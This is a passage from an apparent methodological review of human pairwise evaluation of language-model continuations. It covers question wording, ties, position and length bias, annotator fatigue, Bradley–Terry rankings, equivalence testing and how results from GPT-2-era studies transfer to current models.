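| With a real answer as an example | 25.4% | 63.4% | 45.5% |
| With over-explained passages rewritten | 31.1% | 67.4% | 43.9% |

The first row covers 134 pairs. Most students thought the human answer looked more human in 125 pairs and the AI answer did in 9, but most preferred the human answer in only 53 and the AI answer in 81. The row's percentages imply that in 74 pairs, most students preferred the AI answer while thinking the human answer looked more human, and that the reverse happened in only two.

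Both questions were on the same page, and Zhang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that one may have influenced the answer to the other. The texts were also online answers, where a reader may want information more than a human voice. Still, the gap is too large to ignore when comparing studies of continuations. Welleck and colleagues asked which text was "more natural", and a win rate on that question may be weak evidence of which text readers would prefer.

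A single overall question leaves annotators to decide how much each criterion counts. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend separate, defined criteria because overall quality is vague. But answers on separate criteria can conflict, and then the researcher has to decide which criterion matters more. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages on four criteria and overall. In 10.2% of the pairs, an annotator preferred one reply on one criterion and the other reply on another. The overall question measures what readers prefer more directly, and separate questions can help explain the result.

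### Ties, strong preferences and hard decisions

The question annotators are asked also affects how often they call a tie. In PRIMEAPE, they called a tie in 13.8% of overall judgments, 38.4% of naturalness judgments, 72.4% of truthfulness judgments and 94.6% of safety judgments. The safety rate was presumably so high because most of the replies were harmless. The tie rate for naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. The seven languages had only 15 annotators in total, and one person judged each pair, so this range may reflect a few people's habits more than differences between the languages.

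Suppose annotators make 200 comparisons, choosing system A 80 times, system B 60 times and a tie 60 times. In the table, the first three rows count the ties in different ways, and the last three forbid them:

| Treatment of ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count only A's wins, out of 200 | 40% |
| Give each system half a win per tie | 55% |
| Drop the ties | 57% |
| Forbid ties, and undecided annotators guess evenly | About 55% |
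| Forbid ties, and 45 of the 60 go to A because its text is longer | 62.5% |
| Forbid ties, and 45 of the 60 go to B because its text is longer | 47.5% |

In the last row, the loser becomes the winner even though nobody's real preference has changed. Forcing a choice is harmless if undecided people guess at random, but it can distort the result if they share a rule for breaking ties.

MAUVE told workers to call a tie on no more than one pair in ten, then counted each tie as a win for one of the two systems at random. On average this has the same effect as splitting ties evenly, but it adds noise. With 60 ties in 200 comparisons, the random assignment alone could move the win rate by almost 4 points in either direction.

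The treatment of ties matters most when two systems are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% among the most evenly matched. Dropping the ties made differences look easier to detect than they were. A tie also doesn't necessarily mean that the systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes that interpretation for chatbot contests and recommends considering the properties of the user's request. With continuations, a weak system might do as well as a strong one if the prefix is easy to continue.

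In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) forbade ties between chatbot replies to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. Annotators could say that one reply was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. Forbidding ties probably uncovered some real preferences, since annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But 22% of all pairs had an average preference of about zero because annotators had chosen different replies, so some close calls show up as disagreement when there is no tie option.

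Asking raters how much better one text is gives more detail than asking only which is better, but some people choose the stronger rating much more readily than others. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared 600 pairs of app screens, rather than texts, and rated the winner "better" or "much better". One designer chose "much better" for fewer than 1% of pairs and another for about 94%. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25 on which screen won and 0.10 when the strength had to match as well. A researcher can compare one person's strong and weak preferences, but shouldn't assume that "much better" means the same thing to everyone.

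The kNN-LM study avoids much of this trouble by requiring annotators to choose a text and separately mark hard decisions. This records a preference for every pair and lets the researcher calculate the win rate with and without the hard pairs. If A wins 60% overall but 50% of the hard pairs, its lead comes from pairs where annotators saw a clear difference. If A wins 80% of the hard pairs, undecided annotators may have been using some rule, such as choosing the longer text. As with degrees of preference, this comparison works best within each annotator's own judgments.

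### Which text comes first

Some evidence that order affects people's choices comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In August 2009 it stopped listing equally scored answers from oldest to newest and began shuffling them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so it may be weaker when people compare only two texts.

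Recent comparisons of chatbot replies differ in which position wins more often. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second reply won 41.6% of pairs and the first 36.5%. In PRIMEAPE, excluding ties, annotators chose reply A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. Neither result isolates the effect of order, because the stronger models may have supplied more of the replies in one position. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues mention this possibility in HelpSteer2-Preference.

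A researcher can check whether a text won because of its position by showing the same pair in both orders. If the same text wins both times, its position didn't decide the result. The human experiments in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used this method with 15 pairs of model outputs for each of 25 instructions.

Shuffling the order keeps position from favouring one system, but it doesn't recover the votes that annotators cast by position instead of quality. Suppose annotators automatically click the first text in a fifth of their judgments and otherwise prefer A 70% of the time. With balanced order, A's win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, so A still wins but by a smaller margin.

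### Length, reading time and fatigue

People often choose the longer text. In PRIMEAPE, they picked the longer reply in 60.2% of comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in its human preference data as consistent but modest. Neither result separates the effect of length from that of content, though JudgmentBench's rewriting test came closer to doing so.

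Cutting both continuations to the same number of tokens removes length as a cue but can leave them without endings. MAUVE cut its texts at 256 tokens and told workers not to worry about abrupt endings. That seems fair for GPT-2, whose texts rarely built towards an ending, but a current model might use 250 words to set up a twist that the annotator never sees. A study of complete stories would do better to ask both systems for the same length and discard pairs whose lengths differ by more than, say, 10%.

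Longer texts also give annotators a reason to skim. MAUVE excluded judgments made in under 25 seconds, but the average judgment took only 47 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, the two continuations alone would take more than a minute. Many workers who passed the time check must therefore have skimmed or stopped early. Some texts are bad enough to reject after two sentences, but a worker who stops there will miss any contradiction at the end.

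The minimum time should therefore depend on the number of words. A 200-word prefix and two 150-word continuations total 500 words, which a fast reader would finish in 75 seconds at 400 words a minute. An annotator whose typical time is well below that is probably not reading everything.

Van der Lee and colleagues note that fatigue, practice and earlier items can also affect annotators' judgments during a session, and warn that a fixed order can make these effects look like differences between systems. They suggest shorter tasks, random order and practice examples of very good and very bad texts. Few studies seem to have measured fatigue directly in comparisons of continuations. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, each student judged all 400 pairs and kappa for preference was still between 0.67 and 0.76, so a heavy workload need not ruin agreement. Researchers who shuffle the pairs and record the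 order can check for fatigue by comparing each annotator's early and late judgments.

### Whether the reason comes before or after the choice

The jam experiment suggests that thinking about reasons first can change a preference, which favours asking for the choice before the justification. No study discussed here has tested for this effect in people comparing continuations. In the nearest test, Mikhailov and colleagues had 12 language models compare the PRIMEAPE replies with and without writing a reason before each verdict. On a 100-point measure of how well the models' verdicts matched people's, writing reasons raised the average by 1.4 points when a model judged all the criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 when it judged each one separately. Neither version put the reason after the verdict, and models may respond to the order differently from people.

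Asking for reasons long after the choice causes other problems. DesignPref collected them in a later session, and only 13 of the 20 designers took part. These designers saw their earlier choices marked on the screen, so they could have come up with new reasons for them. Asking immediately after the choice, with both texts still visible, avoids the delay and the loss of participants. To properly test the effect of order, a study would need to randomly assign annotators to write their reasons before or after choosing.

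### A specification for one study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether general readers prefer system A's story continuations to system B's. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, but no experiment has shown that they are the best.

| Part of the study | Choice | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which continuation would you rather keep reading?" A separate group says which follows better from the prefix. | Zhang, Xiang and colleagues got opposite winners from two questions, and asking both together may link the answers. |
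| Pilot | Two wordings, 90 people each, spread over 30 easy and close pairs | About 20 answers on one easy pair could not separate the wordings that Li and colleagues tried. |
| Sample | 400 prefixes: 100 with three judgments each, 300 with one | The earlier calculations favour more prefixes, with enough overlap to measure agreement. |
| Texts | 200-word prefixes and continuations of about 150 words, matched in length | People chose the longer reply 60.2% of the time in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. |
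| Answer | Forced choice, plus a box for hard decisions | Ties can change a win rate by many points, and Peng and colleagues found that people use degrees of preference very differently. |
| Order | Each system first in half of every annotator's pairs, with a few pairs repeated in reverse | Position affected users of Stack Exchange, and repeats also measure consistency. |
| Workload | 30 annotators with about 20 pairs each, after two practice pairs | Li and colleagues found that limiting each person's influence made results easier to repeat. |
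| Reason | One or two sentences quoting both texts, after the choice locks, on a random fifth of pairs | Reasons written first may change the choice, though nobody has tested this on continuations. |
| Exclusions | Rules for reading time and one planted contradiction, fixed before the study starts | The 25-second limit used by Pillutla and colleagues let through people who had not read everything. |

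Researchers should be careful when using a planted contradiction as an attention check. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that removing people who fail attention checks can bias a sample, and that the checks themselves can encourage careless answers. Researchers should calculate the win rate with and without the excluded annotators. If the winner changes, the result depends on which annotators they excluded.

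Papers often leave out the details that readers need to judge such choices. When van der Lee and colleagues surveyed papers from two 2018 conferences, only 55% gave the number of annotators and 18% described who they were. Just 12.5% reported agreement, and the same share explained matters such as the order of the items. A paper on continuations should report:

- the exact question, instructions and example reasons, with a picture of the screen
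- how the researchers chose the prefixes, and the length of every text
- how they recruited, trained and paid the annotators, and how many pairs each person judged
- the answer options, the number of ties or hard decisions, and how these entered the win rate
- how often the first text won, and how often the longer one did
- when annotators wrote their reasons, and how the researchers coded them
- every exclusion rule, and the raw votes before and after exclusions

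The raw votes matter because cleaning can greatly change an agreement figure. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49 for the original judgments. It rose to 0.84 after the team kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and to 0.88 after they also removed pairs with an average preference of zero. This was a sensible way to prepare training data, but 0.49 is the better guide to how far two people reading the same pair would agree, because 0.88 describes only the judgments that were kept.

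## What a win rate can show about the quality of two models

Suppose a researcher follows this specification and system A wins 60% of the comparisons. A may be the better writer, but concluding this from the votes requires several inferences, each of which depends on an assumption that the votes can't confirm.

### From votes to a claim about quality

| Claim | What it assumes | What can break it |
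|---|---|---|
| These readers prefer A's text on prefixes like these | The prefixes are a fair and large enough sample, and readers chose by what they read | Few prefixes, hand-picked prefixes, careless clicking |
| A is the better system for these readers | A's lead would survive other settings, lengths and subjects | One decoding setting, one length, one kind of prefix |
| A writes better than B | Readers notice what matters, and other readers would agree | One group of readers, missed errors, faults that show only across many texts |

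The mix of subjects can change a win rate considerably. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had experts in seven fields compare GPT-3's answers to questions (not continuations) with popular answers from Reddit. Experts chose GPT-3 90% of the time in economics and law, but 24% in history. The paper's average of 62% gives every field equal weight, although three experts judged 15 history questions and one expert judged ten law questions. If every judgment counts equally, GPT-3 won about 78 of 145, or 54%. The right weighting depends on what people will ask the system.

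Hand-picked prompts can also make a sample look larger than it is, because two votes on nearly the same question add little more information than one. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, used a standard set of 200 handwritten questions that includes both "are you a follower or a leader" and "are you a leader or a follower".

A claim about a system also covers text lengths and settings that the study didn't test. A model that keeps a plot coherent for 150 words may not do so for 1,500. If A's nucleus sampling threshold was 0.5 and B's was 0.95, the votes reflect the difference in thresholds as well as any difference between the models.

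Experts and general readers have reached opposite verdicts on the same excerpts, and a reader's language can matter as much as their training. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 in votes on Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of that drop may be noise, because a ranking for a small language group can rest on few votes.

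### Variety across many texts

An annotator who sees one text from each system can't tell whether either system would write much the same thing next time. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) point out that a system built only for quality would produce its single best sentence and nothing else. "I don't know" is often a good reply, but people don't want a chatbot that always gives it. A system that always wrote the same excellent continuation for a given prefix could still win every comparison.

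The team tested three decoding methods on one GPT-2 model, with five settings for each. Crowd workers rated 30-token continuations of 48 news openings, five at a time, and the team converted the ratings into about 38,000 pairwise preferences. Nucleus sampling did best. But when the team compared settings that produced equally varied text, the three methods were about equally good over a wide range, and nucleus sampling led only where variety was low. One decoding method can therefore beat another simply because the researcher chose a setting that makes its text less varied. Reducing variety stops helping at some point, because the most likely continuations are repetitive and workers rated them poorly.

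How much variety matters depends on how people use the system. Suppose A always offers the same solid continuation, while B's drafts vary and beat A's 30% of the time, giving A a 70% win rate. A novelist who asks B for five drafts has an 83% chance of getting at least one that beats A's (1 − 0.7⁵), and with ten drafts the chance is 97%. These figures assume that the drafts vary independently. If the drafts are more alike, the chances are lower, but the novelist may still be better off with B despite its lower win rate.

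A researcher can test for this by showing annotators four continuations from each system and asking which set they prefer. Reporting a measure of variety beside the win rate also helps. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues used entropy, which measures how unpredictable a system's output is for a given prefix. Calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities. Without that access, a researcher can count the share of distinct words or word pairs, which correlated with entropy at 0.80 and 0.77, respectively.

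### Errors that readers miss

Votes can reflect only the faults that readers notice. All three RankGen annotators chose a text in which George V was assassinated years before he became king. Two studies from 2023 examined how common such oversights are, using chatbot answers instead of continuations.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowd workers. The workers marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

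| Style | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The firmer finding is that an assertive tone halved the number of errors workers reported, while the researchers found no such drop.

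Workers also found errors that weren't there. Some answers responded to a different request from the one shown, which made them irrelevant but not factually wrong. Workers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. A bad overall impression may have affected their other judgments, as it did for the students who disliked the cold teacher's accent.

Xu and colleagues found that experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 justifications, compared with 20 of 50 for crowd workers in an earlier project. The crowd workers' reasons were optional, about a third as long, and concerned different questions, so these counts may exaggerate how much more the experts considered accuracy. In both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand. A clear but mistaken answer could therefore still win, even among experts, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

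The closest test for pairwise comparison is in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Researchers took pairs of similar chatbot replies and changed one to three facts, such as a name or a date, in one reply of each pair. Annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the accurate reply in 77% of the rest. So about 63% of all votes went to the accurate reply and 19% to the one with the planted errors.

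Specialists also struggle when a text is long and technical. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists evidently trusted the reports too much.

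Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence gathered by AI fact-checkers. In the first round, they corrected 32 of their mistakes after seeing a correct AI verdict and abandoned only four correct answers because of a wrong verdict. They were judging single claims, and seeing the same claims again may have helped, but the gain is large enough that giving annotators similar support seems worthwhile.

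More capable models may make the problem worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to do worst on this, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Most of the raters were other AI models, but the explanations did not help people either in a small check with 19 students, whose accuracy on maths answers was 83.6% without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

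Readers may also reward signs of accuracy without checking them. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues found that people voting on chatbots that search the web favoured irrelevant citations almost as strongly as citations that supported the text. By contrast, researchers voting on scientific answers in *SciArena* (2025) preferred citations that matched the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed those votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) and found a slight preference for fewer citations from a wider range of sources.

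The researcher first has to decide what counts as an error in a continuation. A model continuing a Wikipedia article has to invent some of the text, so annotators need to know whether to penalise any false date or only one that contradicts the prefix. In fiction, only contradictions count as errors. In either case, one person with enough time and a search engine can check a sample of texts separately, and the researcher can report the error rate beside the win rate.

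### Scores for three or more systems

A study of ten systems can produce 45 win rates, which are hard to read in a table. Researchers usually summarise them with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score and uses the difference between two systems' scores to calculate the expected win rate. MAUVE used this model to compare its nine sources.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, and B's odds against C are 2.33 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so A's odds against C should be 3.5 to 1, a win rate of 78%. On MAUVE's scale, if C's score is 0, B's is 85 and A's is 125.

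A statistical model that scores systems from pairwise votes adds nothing when there are only two systems, because the score difference is the win rate in another form. With three or more systems, votes on A against B and on B against C also help to estimate how A would fare against C, even if nobody has compared those two directly.

Models far apart in a ranking can differ little in win rate. Arena uses the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Moondra and colleagues report that in May 2026 only 50 points separated the first model from the fiftieth. By the Elo formula, the top model would beat the fiftieth 57% of the time (the paper's figure of 53% appears to be a mistake). *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which model comes first.

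The model works only if the win rates are consistent with one another, and they aren't always. In the 2019 evaluation of unlikelihood training, crowd workers preferred human text to the full version of the method by 46 to 26, and the full version to an intermediate one by 38 to 27. Multiplying the odds predicts that human text would beat the intermediate version about 71% of the time, or in 43 of 60 comparisons, but it won only 30. A mismatch of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the study compared many systems and this trio stands out.

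A cycle is a more serious failure. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, all three systems get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If A and B are compared 300 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the model ranks A first, C second and B last. It then predicts that A beats C 53% of the time, although A loses 60% of those comparisons. The ranking comes entirely from how often each pair was compared. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) demonstrates this problem with a simple cyclic game.

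*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as when A beats B on plot, B beats C on style and C beats A on fit with the prefix. They can also arise when every reader is consistent. If one reader ranks the systems ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), any three systems have at least a 1-in-18 chance of forming a cycle if readers' rankings are random. Real rankings are less random, so cycles should be rarer.

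In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) adds another cause: readers notice some differences more easily than others. This can produce a misleading ranking even without a cycle. Suppose each pair gets 100 comparisons, and A beats B 55 times and C 60 times, while B beats C 80 times. A beats both rivals, but the model ranks B first because B has 125 total wins to A's 115. Xing also found more cyclic structure in Arena votes on older models than sampling noise would explain.

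Researchers should therefore report the table of direct win rates alongside the scores. There is often still a clear winner. In the Arena data analyzed in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), the votes violated several of the stricter assumptions behind such rankings, but GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head.

### When a study finds no difference

A finding of "no significant difference" often means only that the study was small. The kNN-LM result was compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 39% to 59%, so either system could be better by a useful margin. To claim that two systems are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller.

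That threshold is the equivalence margin, and it should come from a practical decision. If a new method makes generation twice as expensive, a developer might decide to use it only if it wins at least 55% of comparisons. The margin is then 5 percentage points either side of 50%. The researcher records the margin before collecting any votes, along with the question, the readers and the treatment of ties. After the votes are in, the researcher calculates a 90% interval for the win rate. Checking whether the whole interval lies within the margin is equivalent to testing against each limit at the 5% level.

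| 90% interval for A's win rate | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 47% to 53% | Equivalent for this purpose |
| 51% to 54% | Readers prefer A, but by too little to matter |
| 52% to 58% | Readers prefer A, perhaps by enough to matter |
| 42% to 56% | Too few data to say |

If readers really are evenly split, the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

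> n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

A margin of 5 points requires about 860 judgments, and a margin of 10 points requires about 210. If three annotators judge each pair and their votes are as correlated as in the kNN-LM study, the 5-point margin requires about 1,150.

An even split shows at most that these readers prefer the two systems about equally. Xing distinguishes pairs whose texts are close in value from pairs in which one text is much better but the difference is hard to see. Both can produce an even split. By Xing's calculation, if readers pick up only half as much of a difference, detecting it takes four times as many judgments, and if they pick up none of it, no number is enough. Giving some readers more time or a fact-checker's notes would help distinguish the two cases, because a hidden difference should then affect the votes.

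Two systems can also be equally bad. *RSI Arena* (2026) let visitors to a language-modelling conference and its website compare anonymous models' answers, with separate buttons for a tie and for "both are bad". Of 1,291 valid votes in the main round, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad". A forced choice would have turned both kinds of vote into wins for one of the models.

### From GPT-2 to current models

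Most of the detailed evidence on continuations comes from GPT-2 and models of similar strength. The typical win rates, levels of agreement and reasons annotators gave may not carry over to current models, because much of what annotators reacted to is now rare.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose model A makes gross errors half as often as model B. When only one of the two texts contains a gross error, readers always reject it, and otherwise they choose at random.

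| | Older models | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| A's texts with a gross error | 15% | 1% |
| B's texts with a gross error | 30% | 2% |
| A's win rate | 57.5% | 50.5% |
| Independent judgments needed to detect A's lead | About 350 | About 78,000 |

A still makes errors in half as many texts as B, 1% compared with 2%, but this difference barely affects the win rate. Detecting it by checking texts for errors directly would take about 2,300 texts from each system. Pairwise studies are therefore poor at measuring rare errors, although they can still detect broad differences in style or interest.

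The prefixes may need to change too. Sedoc and Ungar applied item response theory to chatbot prompts. This method, which comes from educational testing, estimates how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. They found that the prompts that best distinguished strong systems from each other differed from those that best distinguished weak ones. A description of a motorway junction may have been enough to show GPT-2's weaknesses, but two current models could both continue it competently. A scene in which three characters each know a different part of a secret might tell them apart.

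Human comparisons of newer models suggest that people still have preferences, but that how often they agree depends on what they can check. In *RSI Arena*, 78% of valid votes picked a winner. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people could run the programs that the models wrote, two experts agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time. In *Search Arena*, experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The two studies used different models and tasks, so being able to check the answers may not explain the whole gap. One remedy for subjective tasks is to have people judge answers to their own questions, because they know what they wanted to find out. Experts did this in one part of *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026).

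Stories offer less to check than programs do. In the study of psychological depth, students compared short stories by recent models, and two students made the same choice only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for RankGen's annotators. The attorneys in JudgmentBench did better with documents by a 2026 model, but those documents differed in quality by design. Large-scale human comparisons of ordinary story continuations by 2025 and 2026 models are still scarce. A direct test would give today's readers the original RankGen prefixes with both the old continuations and new ones from two current models. If agreement fell only on the new pairs, the change would be due to the texts rather than the readers.
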